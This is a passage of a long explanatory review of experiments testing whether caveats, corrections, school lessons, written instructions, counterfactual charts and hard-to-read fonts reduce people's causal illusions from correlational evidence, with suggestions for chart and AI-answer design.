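Without support, people rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the right ones. Code helped them tell the two apart, and citations helped much more. But the interface gave the citation group a large advantage by marking the wrong statements in red and highlighting the mismatch. The result shows that people will believe a system that points out its own errors, but it is weak evidence of whether they can find errors by reading the steps.

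The errors were also numerical. One statement rounded a ratio of 1,844 up to "over 2,000", and another gave a figure for all ages as if it applied only to people aged 45 to 70. But a causal claim can be overstated even when its numbers are correct. If a chatbot wrote that a new checkout page had raised sales, when sales had only risen after the page appeared, its citation would lead to an accurate calculation of the rise. A checker that compared only the numbers would find no error, and the reader might take the correct figure as evidence that the page caused the rise.

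## Do warnings that correlation is not causation work?

A warning can make people more doubtful without making them any better at judging evidence. Suppose a health website carries two claims about blood pressure. A randomized trial supports the claim that a new drug lowers it. The claim that owning a dog lowers it rests on a survey in which dog owners had lower blood pressure, perhaps because healthy people are more likely to get a dog. The figures in this table are invented:

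| Average belief (0 to 100) | Drug | Dog | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Warning that lowers belief in both claims | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Warning that lowers belief in the dog claim only | 80 | 45 | 35 |

If the evidence justifies a belief of 80 in the drug claim and 45 in the dog claim, the warning in the middle row corrects one mistake and creates another of the same size. Readers' discernment, or how much more they believe the well-supported claim than the poorly supported one, stays at 20 points. Only the warning in the last row improves discernment.

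Lowering both beliefs equally can still be useful. If the evidence justified only 65 for the drug and 45 for the dog, readers would have started out too confident about both, and the general warning would correct both beliefs without changing the gap between them. Researchers therefore need to know how much belief the evidence justifies, as well as how far apart the two beliefs are.

Most tests of warnings include no well-supported claim, so they can't show whether a warning is good or just breeds general doubt. An experimenter who asked only about the dog, for example, would see belief fall from 60 to 45 with either warning. *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems* tested different kinds of claim and found that the warning significantly lowered belief only in those that sounded reasonable. But a claim can sound reasonable without good evidence behind it, so this result doesn't show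 how the warning affects well-supported claims.

### Caveats in news stories

Warnings in newspapers are usually caveats, sentences that state a limit of the reported study. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, point out that only 62 of 428 health press releases from 2011 included a suitable one. They suspected that writers omit caveats for fear of confusing or boring readers, and ran four sets of experiments to test whether caveats have either effect.

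In Experiment 1, participants read nine short news stories adapted from real press releases. Three had no caveat, three ended by reporting that the scientists wanted more research before generalizing their results, and three ended with the same caveat plus a reason, such as that the task in the study was quite simple. 83 people rated how confident the researchers were in their findings, from 0 to 100. The call for more research lowered this rating by 14 points, and the version with a reason lowered it by 19. Another 81 people rated how interesting the stories were, and caveats changed their ratings by less than half a point.

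Two follow-ups, each with 99 people, used the same stories with different questions. Participants rated the researchers' caution at an average of 41 without a caveat, 57 with the general one and 62 with the specific one. There was no evidence that the effect depended on education. Caveats made no difference to how easy people found the stories to understand.

In Experiment 2, the caveats did not describe real limitations. For example, a story about testosterone and empathy ended with "One caveat to the findings, however," followed by a statement that testosterone also increased activity in part of the brain. Participants still rated the researchers as 6 points less confident than when the story had no caveat. When the same information followed the words "In an exciting development", the rating did not fall.

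In Experiment 3, Bott and colleagues used four complete press releases, two on topics they expected young adults to like and two on duller ones, with and without their original caveats. Caveats again made the researchers seem less confident, but they changed interest scores by only 0.2 points. The question could detect differences in interest, since the appealing topics scored 10 points higher than the dull ones.

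The table gives the size of each effect as d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Sentences added to the story | What readers rated | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Call for more research | Researchers' confidence | 0.90 |
| Call for more research, with a reason | Researchers' confidence | 1.18 |
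| Call for more research | Researchers' caution | 0.72 |
| Call for more research, with a reason | Researchers' caution | 0.83 |
| Caveat that made no sense | Researchers' confidence | 0.21 |
| Caveats from real press releases | Researchers' confidence | 0.36 |

In Bott and colleagues' Experiment 4, 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom had 40 minutes to decide which press releases deserved a news story. Sixteen of the press releases described correlational studies, and the researchers had added a caveat to about half of the copies each student saw. The caveats explained that the study was correlational, that such research can't show cause and effect, and what kind of study could. They made no difference to which press releases the students chose. Students gave 323 reasons for their decisions about press releases with caveats, and only 17 concerned the caveat. The researchers acknowledge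 that working journalists might react differently.

These results should reassure press officers who worry that caveats put readers off. They don't show that caveats reduce causal illusions, because nobody asked readers whether they believed the causal claim. A reader can recognize that researchers are being careful and still conclude that testosterone reduces empathy. That conclusion may even be sound, since the researchers gave volunteers testosterone and measured the effect, so the caveat in that example had nothing to do with correlation. The ratings also required little understanding. In the nonsense caveats, the word "caveat" was enough to make researchers seem less sure, although readers couldn't have learned from it why the finding might be wrong.

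Bott and colleagues write that they don't yet know whether caveats affect decisions, such as whether to stop taking a medicine. A later paper, *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting* (2025), cites their experiments as evidence that caveats may help reduce unwarranted perceptions of causality, but the experiments did not measure those perceptions.

### From the press release to the news

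A caveat can't help newspaper readers unless it gets into the newspaper. In the trial with nine UK press offices mentioned earlier, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether changing press releases would change the news. The offices sent in drafts of their health press releases, and the researchers randomly assigned 312 of them to four groups:

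- For 64 press releases, they suggested wording that matched the evidence. Drinking wine "may increase" cancer risk if the study was observational, but "increases" it if the study was an experiment.
- For 79, they suggested a sentence about what the study could show, such as that it was observational and does not allow the conclusion that wine caused the extra risk.
- For 80, they suggested both changes.
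- For the other 89, the control group, they suggested only an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion. The researchers then collected 2,257 news stories based on the press releases and coded them without knowing which group each came from.

The researchers analysed the results in two ways. The intention-to-treat analysis compared the groups as assigned, regardless of what the press offices did with the suggestions. The as-treated analysis compared press releases by their final content.

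| News stories with this feature | Intention to treat: suggestion made, or not | As treated: press release had the feature, or not |
|---|---|---|
| Headline that matched the evidence | 56%, 52% | 60%, 32% |
| Main claim that matched the evidence | 62%, 60% | 67%, 39% |
| Statement about whether the study could show a cause | 15%, 10% | 20%, under 1% |

In the intention-to-treat analysis, only the difference in headlines was statistically significant, and it is hard to interpret. The share of matching headlines was 52% in the control group, 49% where the researchers suggested only better wording, 52% where they suggested only the statement, and 62% where they suggested both. If better wording alone improved headlines, the wording group should have had a higher share than the control group.

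The two analyses differ so much because the trial changed few of the press releases. Of the 144 that were due to receive suggestions about wording, 55 already matched the evidence and 30 made no causal claim that needed changing. Press offices rejected the suggestions for another 24, so the trial altered the wording of only 35, about a quarter. Many press releases that got no suggestions were also already cautious. Among press releases about observational studies, 82% of those without suggestions had cautious main claims, compared with 91% of those with them.

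This is partly because press officers had already changed their habits. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of the offices' press releases about observational studies contained an explicit caveat about causation. In the trial, more than 30% of the drafts had one before the researchers suggested anything. Adams and colleagues suggest that the offices changed because they knew researchers were watching, or that offices already improving were more likely to join. The same trend may also explain the fall in overstated press releases that Bratton and colleagues found.

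The as-treated differences are large, but they are correlations. A careful scientist may insist on a caveat in the press release and also repeat it to journalists, so the caveat could reach the news without the press release causing it. Adams and colleagues accept this, but argue that a causal link is more plausible here than for most correlations because journalists are known to work from press releases.

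A rough calculation suggests that both analyses could be right about the causality statements. After the trial's suggestions, 40% of press releases contained a statement in the groups assigned one, compared with 17% in the other groups. If 20% of news stories repeat a statement when the press release has one, and hardly any contain one otherwise, the share of news stories with a statement should differ by about 5 percentage points between the two sets of groups (20% of the 23-point gap). The intention-to-treat analysis found this difference, 15% against 10%, though the calculation predicts lower percentages for both, about 8% and 3%.

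The trial found no sign that adding a caution to a press release reduces news coverage. Journalists covered 53% of the press releases assigned to include a causality statement and 56% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But even when a press release included a clear statement, four out of five of the resulting stories left it out.

### What readers believe after a warning

Three experiments published since the 2021 study of question-answering systems come closer to measuring how a warning affects readers' causal beliefs. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An invented AI system had predicted that he earned less than £30,000. Some participants also read an explanation for each of nine factors, for example that if Tom had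 owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of £30,000 or more. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they would recommend that Tom buy a plant in the hope of earning more.

Asking people whether they recommend buying a plant to earn more is a good way to measure a causal belief without using the word "cause", since the purchase makes sense only if plants raise salaries. In an experiment with 93 people, those who saw the explanations recommended such actions more strongly than those who saw only the prediction. The explanations did not significantly change how strongly people expected plant owners to earn more, so they seem to have affected causal beliefs in particular.

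A second experiment, with 271 people, showed half of them a warning, once on its own page and again before the questions. Among people who saw explanations, the warning lowered their recommendations to about the level of people who saw only the prediction. It made no significant difference for people who saw only the prediction, or for a control group that never heard about an AI system.

The warning may therefore remove a belief that a misleading explanation has just added, without changing older beliefs. But the three groups read different warnings. The control group read the general slogan, the prediction group read that AI systems learn correlations, and the explanation group also read that the explanations described those correlations and not the causes of higher salaries. The explanation group's warning may have worked better because it was longer and more specific. Each group had only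 about 45 people, and Tešić and Hahn did not test whether the warning's effect differed between groups.

Tešić and Hahn could have tested whether the warning helped people tell plausible causes from implausible ones, because their nine factors included some plausible causes of a higher salary, such as an advanced degree, along with office plants and expensive haircuts. The warning appeared to lower the recommendations for nearly all of the factors, but Tešić and Hahn did not check whether it also discouraged people from recommending the degree.

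Irving, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Statistical Misinformation About Scientific Findings in the Media*, tested a correction that came after the claim. Their 129 participants read an invented news story in ten short messages. The fourth said that watching television for more than 3.5 hours a day causes faster cognitive decline. For half the participants, the ninth message explained that the study had found only a correlation, and that cognitive decline might lead people to watch more television or a third factor such as age might play a role. When they answered questions about the story in their own words, these participants made fewer causal inferences and more correlational ones than the others.

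The result is encouraging but limited. Irving and colleagues wrote most of the questions about the story ("Based on the results of this study, can we conclude...") to measure inferences rather than beliefs, so someone could answer correctly and still think that television dulls the mind. About four in five participants had a university degree, and many were probably contacts of the researchers, who recruited through email and social media. No group read the story without the causal claim, so we can't tell how much of the false impression remained after the correction.

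In August 2026, Calvin Isch, Duncan Watts and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published the largest test, an experiment with 1,105 American graduates. According to the online magazine Silicon Canals, each participant read one of 28 real abstracts from leading social science journals. The abstracts used causal language, although all the studies were cross-sectional, meaning that they measured everything at a single point in time. Some participants read the original abstract, some read it with a note that the study could not establish causality on its own, and some also got feedback, labelled as coming from an AI, that pointed out the problems. Others read a version rewritten to describe only associations.

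The researchers measured the effect in three ways. They first asked whether the study provided causal evidence. According to the abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) reprints, the note lowered agreement by 0.4 and the rewriting by 0.3, effects that Isch and colleagues call medium-sized. Average agreement still stayed on the "agree" side of the seven-point scale in every group. They also asked participants to summarize the study, and used a language model to find summaries that made causal claims:

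| Version of the abstract | People | Summaries with a causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 216 | 71% |
| Original with a note | 229 | 64% |
| Original with a note and AI feedback | 202 | 59% |
| Rewritten in associational language | 240 | 50% |

The 7-point drop with the note alone was not significant, but the drop with the note and feedback was. The two drops differ by only 5 points, which could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that specific feedback works better than a plain note.

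Finally, participants answered an indirect question about whether changing one thing would change the other. This question came closest to measuring causal beliefs, and neither the notes nor the rewriting significantly changed the answers.

The warning may have failed because there was little for it to undo. When another 218 people answered the belief questions before and after reading an abstract, their answers changed only slightly. If a causal abstract hardly raises belief, a warning that removes its influence can't lower belief by much. Tešić and Hahn's results fit this account, because their warning made a clear difference only where an explanation had raised belief. People who already think that breakfast improves grades may have other reasons for thinking so, and they won't stop because one study turns out to be weak.

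Across these experiments, warnings had large effects on how confident the researchers seemed, medium effects on whether people thought a study provided causal evidence, and smaller or undetectable effects on how people described the finding and what they believed about the world. This comparison is rough because the warnings and participants also differed. But a warning will probably look more effective if readers are asked only about the study than if they are asked what they now believe or would do.

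The notes had a much larger effect on language models than on people. With the original abstracts, 99% of GPT-4.1's summaries made causal claims. The note cut this to 42%, and the note with feedback cut it to 30%. Rewriting the abstract, which worked best for people, left it at 90%. In a test of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a prompt that asked for caution reduced unhedged causal claims to an average of 5%. A chatbot could therefore apply the warning to its own summary instead of leaving the reader to do it.

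### Why a warning may fail

In the psychologist Michael Wogalter's model, which Law and colleagues recommend to designers, people must notice a warning, understand it, accept that it matters and then act on it. If 70% of the readers who reach each of these four stages get through it, only 24% get through them all (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

Many warnings fail at the start because they are passive, so people can carry on without responding to them. Active warnings block users until they respond, as some web browsers do before opening a dangerous page. Law and colleagues chose a passive message because even short delays can harm data analysis. Tešić and Hahn's warning appeared repeatedly on its own page, which may be one reason it had an effect. The same approach would annoy users of a commercial product.

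Readers who notice a warning may decide that it doesn't apply, as Law and colleagues suspect happened when every answer sounded sensible. A message that appears under both sound and unsound claims, such as a chatbot's standard disclaimer, also doesn't help readers tell which claims are sound.

Readers can also overlook cautious wording. *Correlation or causation?* (Busch, 2026) describes an Arizona State University experiment on the disputed claim that taking Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, is connected with autism. The researchers expected people to agree most with "a mere link", less with "increases risk" and least with "causes". People agreed with all three at similar rates, except that college graduates were less likely to agree with "causes". Anyone who believes Tylenol causes autism should also agree that there is a link, but if most people had accepted only a correlation, far fewer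 should have agreed with "causes". Gershman and Ullman found that even standard correlational phrases can lead readers to infer a cause.

A warning that comes after a claim has to displace an explanation the reader has already formed. In a classic experiment that Bott and colleagues describe, people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, and then that the closet had been empty. When asked about the cause, they still mentioned the cylinders. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. One explanation is that people prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one, which is why Irving and colleagues included other explanations in their correction. Naming a likely confounder, such as age, gives readers another explanation, which a bare "correlation is not causation" does not.

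Irving and colleagues did not compare their correction with a simple denial, so they can't show that the alternative explanation made the correction work. None of the three experiments on beliefs compared a warning before the claim with the same warning after it. Bott and colleagues put their caveats at the end of each story and expected them to fail for the same reason as the correction about the fire. They suggest that the caveats worked because readers had only inferred the doubtful conclusion rather than reading it stated outright, or because the questions were about confidence and not causes.

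Time may weaken a warning further. People soon forget the details of a text and remember its gist, and Bott and colleagues point out that a caveat is rarely part of the gist. Someone who reads about wine and cancer may remember only the headline when buying a bottle days later. In all the experiments described here, participants answered within minutes of reading the warning, so the results don't show how long its effect lasts.

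### Learning to doubt every correlation

People can also make the opposite mistake and take the warning too far. In *Improving the teaching of “correlation does not equal causation” in Introductory Psychology*, Courtney Stevens and colleagues report how 123 students at a small American college answered an exam question about a study that had found a positive correlation between mood and social media use. The students had to say what they could conclude from the study.

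| Answer | Students |
|---|---|
| A causal relationship is possible in either direction (correct) | 63% |
| No causal relationship is possible | 31% |
| One causes the other, in a stated direction | 6% |

Students were five times as likely to rule out a causal link as to assume one. The share who ruled one out ranged from 23% to 46% across five classes. Both instructors had taught the possible explanations of a correlation, including a causal link in either direction, so the students had heard more than the warning that correlation is not causation.

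Stevens and colleagues suspect that the examples used in teaching, as well as the slogan, may mislead students. Teachers like to use absurd correlations, such as the one between ice cream sales and shark attacks, because students see at once that neither causes the other. A student who sees only examples like these could reasonably conclude that correlations never reflect causes. Most claims that people need to judge, such as those about diets, medicines or schools, are more plausible than these examples.

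The evidence comes from one question at one college, with no comparison group taught in another way, so it can't show that the slogan caused the error. The wrong answer may also have confused some students who understood the point. Stevens and colleagues describe it in one place as ruling out a causal relationship and in another as ruling out a causal conclusion. The study in the question could not support a causal conclusion, so students who read the answer the second way had good reason to choose it.

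Doubting every correlation is a mistake because correlations are sometimes the best evidence available. In the 1950s Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a consultant to tobacco firms, questioned whether the correlational evidence was enough to show that smoking caused lung cancer. Doubt would have been justified, however, about estrogen therapy after menopause. A large study of nurses linked it to a lower risk of heart disease, but randomized trials later found the opposite, with benefits only for younger women. The warning that correlation is not causation applied to both findings, so people could not have used it alone to decide which one to trust.

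To improve discernment, a message has to vary with the evidence. Adams and colleagues' press-release statements did this by giving a caveat for an observational study and explaining, for a randomized trial, that such a trial is one of the best ways to find out whether a treatment has an effect. The statements about random assignment in an experiment by Steffens and colleagues, which Seifert and colleagues describe, also varied with the evidence. But that experiment had no group that read the same reports without the statements, so it can't show how much of the students' discernment came from them.

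## Does anything work better than a warning?

A bare warning leaves readers to work out what else might explain a correlation. Some researchers have therefore taught people how to do this. Others have redesigned the chart or the text, either to make it easier or to slow people down.

### Practice at finding other causes

Seifert and colleagues wrote a ten-minute worksheet for third- and fourth-year psychology students at a large American university. It described a real study of workers, conducted by the Educational Testing Service, an exam organization. In the best-paid jobs, 84% of workers had taken Algebra 2, a high school maths course, compared with 50% in the worst-paid jobs. Twenty states then made the course compulsory.

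At first, 66% of the students found the study convincing and 63% thought the states had made a good decision. The worksheet then had them consider how students who choose algebra might differ from those who don't. They judged other explanations, such as algebra students coming from richer families, and saw diagrams with arrows for the possible causes. By the end, 79% of the students who had first accepted the claim agreed that being smart could lead both to taking algebra and to getting a good job.

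The students did two tasks in each of three sessions, held before the worksheet, just after it and a week later, with new topics each time. In one task, they read a news story, such as one advising students to listen to music while revising, then rated the study and wrote a critique. In the other, they drew the causal links that could explain a headline such as "Smiling increases longevity". Of the 240 students on the course, 97 attended all three sessions.

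| Average score | Before | Just after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons given for doubting the causal claim (0–4) | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
| Kinds of causal explanation drawn (0–4) | 1.68 | 2.44 | 2.40 |
| How well the study supports the claim (1–5) | 3.37 | 3.42 | 3.10 |

The drawing score counts the headline's own explanation as one of the four kinds, so a student who always drew that one would have gone from less than one rival explanation to about one and a half.

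The study had no control group, so it isn't clear that the worksheet caused the gains. The students did the same two tasks three times and may have improved with practice. They were also taking a research methods course, although it had not yet covered correlational and experimental designs. Seifert and colleagues add that the students may have become critical of every study, including sound experiments. The study couldn't test for this because all its test stories were about surveys.

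The ratings of support fit the worksheet explanation least well, because they hadn't changed right after the lesson and didn't fall until a week later. Seifert and colleagues suspect that students rated whether the data agreed with the claim. One student gave a study 4 out of 5 but wrote that it couldn't determine the cause because it was correlational. Their suggestion would explain why the ratings stayed high at first, but not why they fell later.

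Seifert and colleagues also describe a term-long course in which Mueller and Coon taught introductory psychology students to interpret correlational findings. The students' error rate fell from 28% to 7%, but that study had no control group either.

### A school lesson about control groups

The best-tested method is a lesson that teaches teenagers to ask what would have happened without the supposed cause. Itxaso Barberia and other psychologists first tried it in 2013 with 62 teenagers at a technology and robotics summer camp. Those who had the 80-minute lesson rated a useless medicine as less effective than a randomly chosen control group did, and both groups rated an effective medicine about the same.

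Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, brought the lesson to Spanish schools. Instructors first tricked the students by giving them a metal ring and saying that its new material improved physical and mental performance. Students solved a maze and played a memory game only while wearing the ring, so they had no results without it for comparison. Volunteers then did balance and flexibility exercises, first without the ring and then with it, so they had already warmed up when they put it on. Afterwards, 90% of the students in the main study said the ring worked at least a little.

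The instructors then admitted that the ring did nothing and explained what was wrong with the tests. They used the example of a cold remedy to show why people must compare recovery with and without a treatment. To explain confounders, they pointed out that if a fertilized farm in rainy Bilbao grows bigger plants than an unfertilized one in the Sahara, the fertilizer may not be the reason.

The main study covered 1,668 students in 40 schools. The control group spent the same time in a workshop on another scientific subject. Everyone then played a doctor treating 40 patients with a useless drug and 40 with one that worked. A follow-up six months later used a new story, in which students tested whether an injection made evil aliens harmless.

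Martínez and colleagues report an effect of d = 0.48 on ratings of the useless drug straight after the lesson, and 0.27 six months later. These figures appear to understate the effect, because they match the rank-biserial correlations calculated from the paper's test statistics, not d. A rank-biserial correlation of 0.48 means that a randomly chosen student who had the lesson gives a lower rating than a randomly chosen student who didn't about 74% of the time, with ties counted as half. The table converts the figures to the usual d, assuming that the ratings followed a bell curve.

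| | Students | Effect on ratings of the useless treatment (d) | Effect on ratings of the working treatment (d) | Share of cases treated: lesson, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 280 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 52%, 67% |
| Main study | 1,660 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 53%, 66% |
| Six months later | 348 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 60%, 66% |

None of the differences for the effective drug was statistically significant. The lesson therefore improved discernment, at least at first, because students became more doubtful about the useless drug but not the effective one. Students who had the lesson also tested the useless drug better, by leaving almost half of the patients untreated. Martínez and colleagues estimate that this better testing explains part of the effect, and that the rest came from students paying more attention to the untreated patients.

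In the main study, the researchers assigned whole classes to the lesson or the control workshop because pandemic rules kept classes apart. They then analysed the students as if each had been assigned separately, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The effect is so large that it would almost certainly remain after correcting for this.

The six-month result is less secure. The control group was 96 students from other classes in the same schools who had never done a task of this kind. Everyone in the lesson group had done one six months earlier, after which the researchers explained the study's purpose. Some of the remaining effect may come from that experience. The difference between the lesson's effect on the useless injection and its effect on the working one was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.040).

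The tests covered only one of the two mistakes called causal illusions. Students had to notice that two recovery rates were equal, which is what the cold-remedy example teaches. Nobody tested whether they would also doubt that a real correlation between breakfast and grades was causal, a case where the Bilbao example would be relevant.

### A few minutes of reading

In *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, Chow, Goldwater and colleagues (2024) tested whether written instructions could replace a lesson. Participants rated the useless drug Cloveritol on a scale from −100 to +100. Some first read a paragraph explaining that clinical trials compare patients who get a drug with patients who don't. Others read the paragraph and then practised on three claims by drug companies, with feedback on each. A control group read only the instructions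 for the task.

In the first two experiments, 503 people chose which patients to treat. The extra instructions lowered their ratings of the drug by about 7 points, a small effect (d of about 0.2). Roughly half of this came from treating fewer patients, and the other half could have been chance. In the third experiment, the researchers decided who got the drug, and the instructions had no clear effect on the 382 participants. There was only weak evidence that the practice helped when most patients recovered.

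The instructions worked best in the fourth experiment, where 386 people saw all the results at once as four totals. The paragraph alone lowered ratings by about 8 points, and the paragraph with practice lowered them by 11 (d of about 0.4). People who had practised still gave the drug a rating above 0 when most patients recovered.

Unlike the study in Spanish schools, these experiments included no drug that worked, so the instructions may simply have made people more doubtful about drugs. Participants also rated the drug within minutes of reading them. Chow and colleagues expect the effect to be weaker after a delay and don't know whether it would carry over to topics other than medicine.

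### Charts that show similar cases

A chart can include a comparison to help readers reason counterfactually, which means considering what would have happened without the supposed cause if everything else had stayed the same. Nobody can observe that directly, but software can search the data for cases that resemble those in the chart and differ in the supposed cause.

Wang, Borland and Gotz (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference*, describe how to build such a chart. The user picks a group, such as students in a breakfast club. For each student outside the club, the software adds up the distances to every member. The distance between two students is small if they have similar values on the other recorded variables. The software then selects the students with the smallest totals, as many as there are club members. The display shows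 the club, the similar students and everyone else in three separate charts.

The invented school shows why this can help and how it can go wrong. High grades go to 70% of its 100 organized students and 30% of its 100 disorganized ones. Suppose 50 students join a breakfast club, and 40 of them are organized.

| Group (invented data) | Organized | High grades |
|---|---|---|
| 50 club members | 40 | 31 (62%) |
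| All 150 other students | 60 | 69 (46%) |
| 50 others with the smallest total distance | 50 | 35 (70%) |
| 50 others, each matched to one member | 40 | 31 (62%) |

The club has no effect, but the usual comparison with all the other students makes it look 16 points better, and the counterfactual group makes it look 8 points worse. The software picks only organized outsiders because each of them differs from only 10 members, while a disorganized outsider differs from 40. Matching each member to one similar outsider gives the right answer. With more variables the distortion would be smaller, but total distance still favours typical cases over a group with the same mix as the original. *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* mentions other matching methods from statistics that designers could use instead, but no method can match people on something that wasn't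 recorded.

The same article describes an earlier experiment with a prototype called CoFact. People who saw the counterfactual group were better at spotting correlations that other variables in the data explained more accurately. According to Wang and colleagues, they were also more confident about strong relationships and less confident about weak ones. A tool that helps people tell the two apart should have this effect, although confidence doesn't show whether their judgments were correct.

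Wang and colleagues ran their own experiment with 32 current or former university students. Each person answered questions using three kinds of display: the chosen group alone, the group beside everyone else, and the counterfactual version. People described the charts almost perfectly with all three. On questions about what would happen if one variable changed, the displays did not differ significantly overall, though people did better with the counterfactual display than with the chosen group alone. On broader "what if" questions, people gave the most correct answers with the counterfactual display, and the differences between displays were significant.

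For the first set of predictions, Wang and colleagues hid the last 5% of each data set and checked people's answers against it. The hidden rows contain the same correlations as the rest, so someone could score full marks just by extending a correlation. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether people were judging correlation or causation, and say they did not study whether the charts guard against false beliefs about causes.

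About ten minutes after the session, people remembered an average of 1.8 of the data sets they had seen with counterfactual charts and 0.4 of those they had seen with the chosen group alone. The paper reports F = 1.12 and p < 0.0001 for this result, but that F value corresponds to p = 0.34, so at least one of these figures is wrong. People had also spent longer on the counterfactual charts, which could explain why they remembered more of those data sets.

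The simpler predictions took 155 seconds with the counterfactual display, compared with 72 seconds with one chart, and the broader ones took 232 seconds, compared with 131. Some participants said that the additional charts could "muddy the waters".

### Hard-to-read text and foreign languages

If quick, intuitive thinking produces causal illusions, slowing people down might weaken the illusions. In *A hard to read font reduces the causality bias*, Díaz-Lago and Matute (2019) randomly assigned people to do the contingency-learning task in an easy-to-read or hard-to-read font. The illusion was weaker with the hard-to-read font.

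Dalla Bona's *The Impact of Perceptual (Dis)fluency on Causality Heuristics* reports two experiments that found no evidence that hard-to-read text weakens causal illusions. The first, run online with 200 people, varied the contrast between text and background. The low-contrast text was harder to read, but the illusion was just as strong. The second, with 100 people, compared fonts, as the original study had done, and also found no effect. An experiment with 100 people could miss a small effect, but together the two results give designers little reason to make text harder to read. Research on memory has produced similar results. *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* lists several failures to confirm that Sans Forgetica, a font with gaps in its letters, helps people remember what they read.

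Findings on using a foreign language also conflict. Díaz-Lago and Matute, in *Thinking in a Foreign language reduces the causality bias* (2019), gave the task to 36 native English speakers in one experiment and 80 native Spanish speakers in another. They concluded that presenting information in a foreign language could protect people from causal illusions. In a 2025 talk at an Italian psychology conference, *Da H1 a H0*, researchers reported that a foreign language does not reduce the illusion.

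A foreign language may even make a related mistake more common: believing that good or bad deeds bring about later good or bad fortune, even when no plausible link exists. *What goes around comes around* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 1,875 bilingual people, who endorsed this belief more when they read the stories in a foreign language. The task differs from judging a medicine, so this doesn't directly contradict the 2019 result, but it is a much larger body of evidence that a foreign language doesn't generally make people more careful about causes.

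### What could go into a chart or an AI answer

The methods that ask more of people have generally had longer tests:

| Method | Time it takes | Longest delay before a test | New topics | Tested on a working cause too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worksheet on other causes | 10 minutes | One week | New news stories | No |
| School lesson | One session of about 90 minutes | Six months | From medicine to aliens | Yes |
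| Written instructions | A few minutes | None | None | No |
| Counterfactual charts | 1 to 2 extra minutes per question | 10 minutes, for memory only | Several data sets | Only in part |

The school lesson has the best evidence, but it takes 90 minutes of teaching and a metal ring, which a chatbot can't give each user. Schools are the natural place for it, and the results suggest a single session can still help months later.

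The short instructions would fit beside a chart, and they worked best when people saw totals, which is how charts and AI answers usually present data. But the paragraph by Chow and colleagues could backfire with real correlations. It says a higher recovery rate among treated patients suggests the drug has some effect, but doesn't mention that trials assign patients at random. Someone who applied this rule to the invented school's survey would conclude that breakfast works. A version for charts would also need to prompt readers to ask how the two groups came to differ.

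Charting software could add a counterfactual group whenever a user filters a table, but it would have to match cases well and on the right variables. If breakfast raises grades by keeping students alert, comparing only equally alert students would hide a real effect. The method suits large tables with many similar rows. It would work poorly for the 50 states in Law and colleagues' experiments, because few states resemble each other in everything but the supposed cause. Replacing a two-bar graph with a scatterplot is much easier, though it only weakens the impression of a cause.

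An AI system could most easily borrow from the worksheet. Seifert and colleagues recommend that news stories name other possible causes, and a chatbot could do the same in every answer about a correlation. Okumura found that models can supply such explanations when asked in a follow-up prompt. But the students in the worksheet study had to think of the explanations themselves, and reading a ready-made list may teach people less. A chatbot could instead ask the user one of the worksheet's questions, such as who chooses to eat breakfast, before giving its own view. That would take more effort than reading a caveat, and people who want a quick answer might skip it.
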